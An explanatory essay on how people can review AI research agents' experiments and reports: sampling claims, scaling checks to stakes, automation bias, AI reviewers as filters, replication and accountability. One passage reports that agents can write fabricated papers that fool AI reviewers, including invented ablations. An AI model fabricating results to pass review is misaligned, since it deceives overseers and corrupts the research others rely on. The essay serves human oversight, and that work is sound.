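Finding no errors in a sample of ten claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because a true error rate of 20% is still just about plausible. When a check does find an error, there are probably others, so the reviewer should correct that claim and also look for a common cause, such as one faulty script behind several numbers. The reviewer should always check the headline claim and sample from the rest.

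### Matching the effort to the cost of a mistake

Whether a check is worth doing depends on what people will do with the result. The expected saving is

chance that the conclusion is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new learning-rate schedule is useless, and fresh runs would reveal this 80% of the time. If the team plans to use the schedule in a training run where a mistake would waste 5,000 GPU-hours, the expected saving from fresh runs is 800 GPU-hours. Ten fresh runs at 24 GPU-hours each would use 240, so they are well worth doing. If a mistake would waste only 500 GPU-hours, the expected saving is 80, and a ten-minute look at the register and the training times makes more sense.

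The probabilities are guesses, but the costs often differ so much that rough guesses are good enough. A reasonable scale might be:

| What the result will be used for | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next cheap experiment | Compare the register with the results table |
| Changing a method that colleagues rely on | Also recompute the headline and add fresh seeds |
| A published paper | Also trace a random sample of claims and have an expert read raw data |
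| Treating patients, or releasing a model with dangerous abilities | Also have another team repeat the work independently |

A result can move down this table without anyone noticing. For example, an agent's quick test of an idea gets a minimal check, a colleague cites the result in a planning document, and three months later a large project depends on it. If the result were labelled with its level of review, such as "register checked, no fresh runs", the colleague would see how little it had been checked.

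### What reviewers miss

People who review machine output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to counter it. Participants judged whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors, and some got prompts designed to make them think before deciding. People prompted about assumptions missed errors least often, and people given what-if prompts missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably. A reviewer might therefore do better to ask what a conclusion takes for granted than to imagine alternative scenarios. However, the study used a writing task, so the result may not carry over to experiments.

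Another precaution that takes little effort is to read the plan and the run table and write down a conclusion before opening the agent's summary. In the learning-rate example, a reader who had already seen that one seed produced the whole gain would not find the summary's "+2.5 points" convincing.

Reviewers also need skills they can lose by delegating experiments to agents, such as a sense of what a model's training error should be halfway through a run. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that science students may need periods of training without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Experienced reviewers could also practise by occasionally running an experiment themselves.

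Controlled studies only partly address the central question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people on agents' steps, not on finished research reports. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but it has only 20 runs per condition and treats the patterns of interaction between conditions as exploratory. If an outcome occurs in 10 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

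A more direct experiment would be practical. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five evaluators reproduced results from 20 published papers, some with an agent's help and some without, in a randomised order. Researchers could apply the same design to agents' write-ups, planting known faults in half of them and varying whether reviewers get the summary, the claim table or the full logs. The results would show how many faults reviewers catch per hour under each arrangement, which a team needs to know to choose between them.

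### Where the time goes

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving from AI gained just under seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). But among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

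A quarter of the average time saving is about an hour and three quarters a week. At that pace, a thorough check of a Kosmos report, estimated earlier at 86 to 115 hours, would take a year or more.

In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. "Later stages" includes physical experiments and data collection, so the 44% doesn't measure a shortage of reviewers and may include, for example, biologists who have time to read but no free lab bench. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and they estimated their own savings.

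In the chat records studied by Liao and colleagues, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the remaining output outside the chat, and some may have needed no check. Agents that run experiments produce much longer chains of work than a chat does, so following up on even a third of the steps would be a full-time job.

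### Should people read everything?

Reviewers have limited time, and researchers disagree about how to spend it. One proposal is that people should read all of an agent's work. A person who has followed a project from the start knows what was tried and can spot a result that doesn't fit. Full reading also avoids trusting one model's judgment of another and makes clear who reviewed the work.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. If two reviewers each find 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 51%, so adding a second reviewer still leaves about half of the errors undetected.

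These reviewers had manuscripts but no logs, and people with a run register might do much better. A complete log is far longer than a paper, though. Reading all of it is realistic for a short experiment with an important result, but a team with many agents would end up skimming.

### AI reviewers as a filter

Human review takes less time if AI reviewers examine everything and pass only the suspicious cases to people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. That compares well with the trials of human reviewers, although the papers and errors were different.

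The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Agents' write-ups are especially likely to omit information, and a reviewer with a run register could find some omissions by counting runs. Litvak did not measure false alarms. Pooling several reviewers' findings combines their false alarms as well as the real errors they catch, and a person has to work through both.

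Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Litvak's systems overlapped only partly, perhaps because they included different companies' models and specialised tools. A team that wants a second AI opinion should therefore get it from a different developer's model.

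An agent can also write its paper to get past AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to fool them, and others in which rewording a paper without changing its content altered its score. A reviewer who sees only the text can do little to detect fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that even completely invented ablations would look normal. The audit by Luo and colleagues showed that access to logs and code considerably improves detection.

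Filters must also select the findings that deserve a person's attention, and models seem poor at such judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for preferences they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 77% in the final benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so its result is barely distinguishable from chance.

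*TASTE* covers proposals, and finished experiments may be easier to judge because there is evidence to inspect. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the models had no web search. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let a model alone decide which findings people never see.

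Some disagreements in the experiment arose only because one researcher had misread a proposal. A short conversation can fix that, so discussion may also help human reviewers. The rise in agreement came from discussion and the confidence filter together, so it is unclear how much the conversations contributed.

AI reviewers are most useful for adding checks. A team can have people examine everything an AI reviewer flags, plus a random sample of what it passes. If 22 randomly chosen claims from the passed reports all hold up, probably fewer than one in ten claims in those reports is wrong.

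### Counting only replicated results

Under a stricter rule, a result would not count until someone had replicated it. The advantage is that replication doesn't depend on the write-up being honest or complete. It would have lowered the best-of-many scores in InnovationEval whatever the agents had written. Published human research also gives little reason to accept results on trust. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2018 study requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

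It matters what counts as replication, because running the same code again repeats any bug in it. Ding and colleagues identified nine research systems that work in a fully closed loop, and in seven of them the loop only re-ran things mechanically. The only one of the nine with external validation predates language-model agents. A worthwhile replication needs at least new seeds, and preferably new code written from the paper's description by a person or agent that has not seen the original code.

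Time and money limit how widely the rule can apply. A five-minute training run is easy to repeat, but cells take just as long to grow the second time. Google DeepMind notes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and are expensive to build. The rule would also hold back negative results and early leads that other researchers could use immediately, with suitable caution. It works better as a condition for making costly decisions than for sharing results.

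### Slowing experiments to the pace of review

If agents deliver ten reports a week and a team can review six, the team will have 40 unread reports after ten weeks. The simplest remedy is to let an agent start a new project only when a person has finished reviewing an old one.

The case for a limit is stronger when experiments build on each other, because two weeks of review could easily save two months of work based on a wrong conclusion. Suppose a project depends on five conclusions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If review removes four fifths of the wrong conclusions before anyone builds on them, that chance rises to about 90%.

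A strict limit would also waste much of what agents are good for. Many experiments use few resources and fail in obvious ways, so they don't need review before the next attempt. Some delays would hold back useful results. Google DeepMind describes a search for drugs against liver fibrosis in which its Co-Scientist agent picked three candidates and the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. Competition also discourages delay, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose to others.

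Restricting how results are used, instead of restricting the experiments, avoids most of these problems. Agents can keep experimenting, but nobody may scale up a method, publish it or base a large project on it until a person has checked it as thoroughly as the stakes require. Unread reports will still build up, but they do little harm if nothing important depends on them. This seems the most practical of the proposals, and it can be combined with AI reviewers that sort the queue and with replication when the stakes are high.

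### Who answers for the result

Any of these arrangements can fail if everyone assumes that someone else did the checking. An essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, calls this a "responsibility gap", in which no particular person is responsible when an agent's error causes harm. *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, the Hastings Center's summary of the essay's proposals, says that institutions may need new roles such as AI-validation specialists, and that some decisions, including funding awards and approval for publication, may warrant strict limits on automation.

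A specialist could help with run registers and statistics, which many scientists would set up badly. But the project's own researchers may then stop checking and treat the specialist's signature as enough. The specialist may also know too little about the field to see that a membrane difference of one percentage point means nothing. It is probably better to name one researcher who answers for the conclusion and to give that person the specialist's help and the authority to hold the result back.

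According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, journals already bar AI tools from being listed as authors and require researchers to disclose their use. A sentence such as "we used AI to assist with analysis" meets that requirement without telling a reviewer what the AI did or how its output was checked. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* is a better model because it names the agents and their versions, lists what they did, describes the checks made on their output before it was used in the results, and reports the errors those checks caught.

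Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code as well. Logs can contain patient data, passwords or unpublished ideas, and a long project may produce more logs than any reviewer could read. Journals could reasonably ask researchers to publish a claim table and run register, and to give an editor the full logs when someone raises a specific doubt.

Companies that don't publish their experiments need another way to show that review is keeping up. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They propose several measures that a company could track:

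| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether important choices depend more on AI | Fairly low |
| How researchers divide their time | Whether review is growing with the agents' output | Fairly low |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without permission | Whether approval points are disappearing | Fairly low |
| Retrospective studies of errors that passed review | How well the review works | Highest |

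Measures that take little effort to collect, such as hours spent on review, are easy to misread without a retrospective study. Researchers may spend fewer hours on review because they have better tools or because they have stopped looking for errors. Counting the defects in work that was already accepted can show which explanation is right. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if defects and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions rose together. They also suggest that companies report some figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, because a company is unlikely to publish a count of its own missed errors while its competitors keep theirs private.
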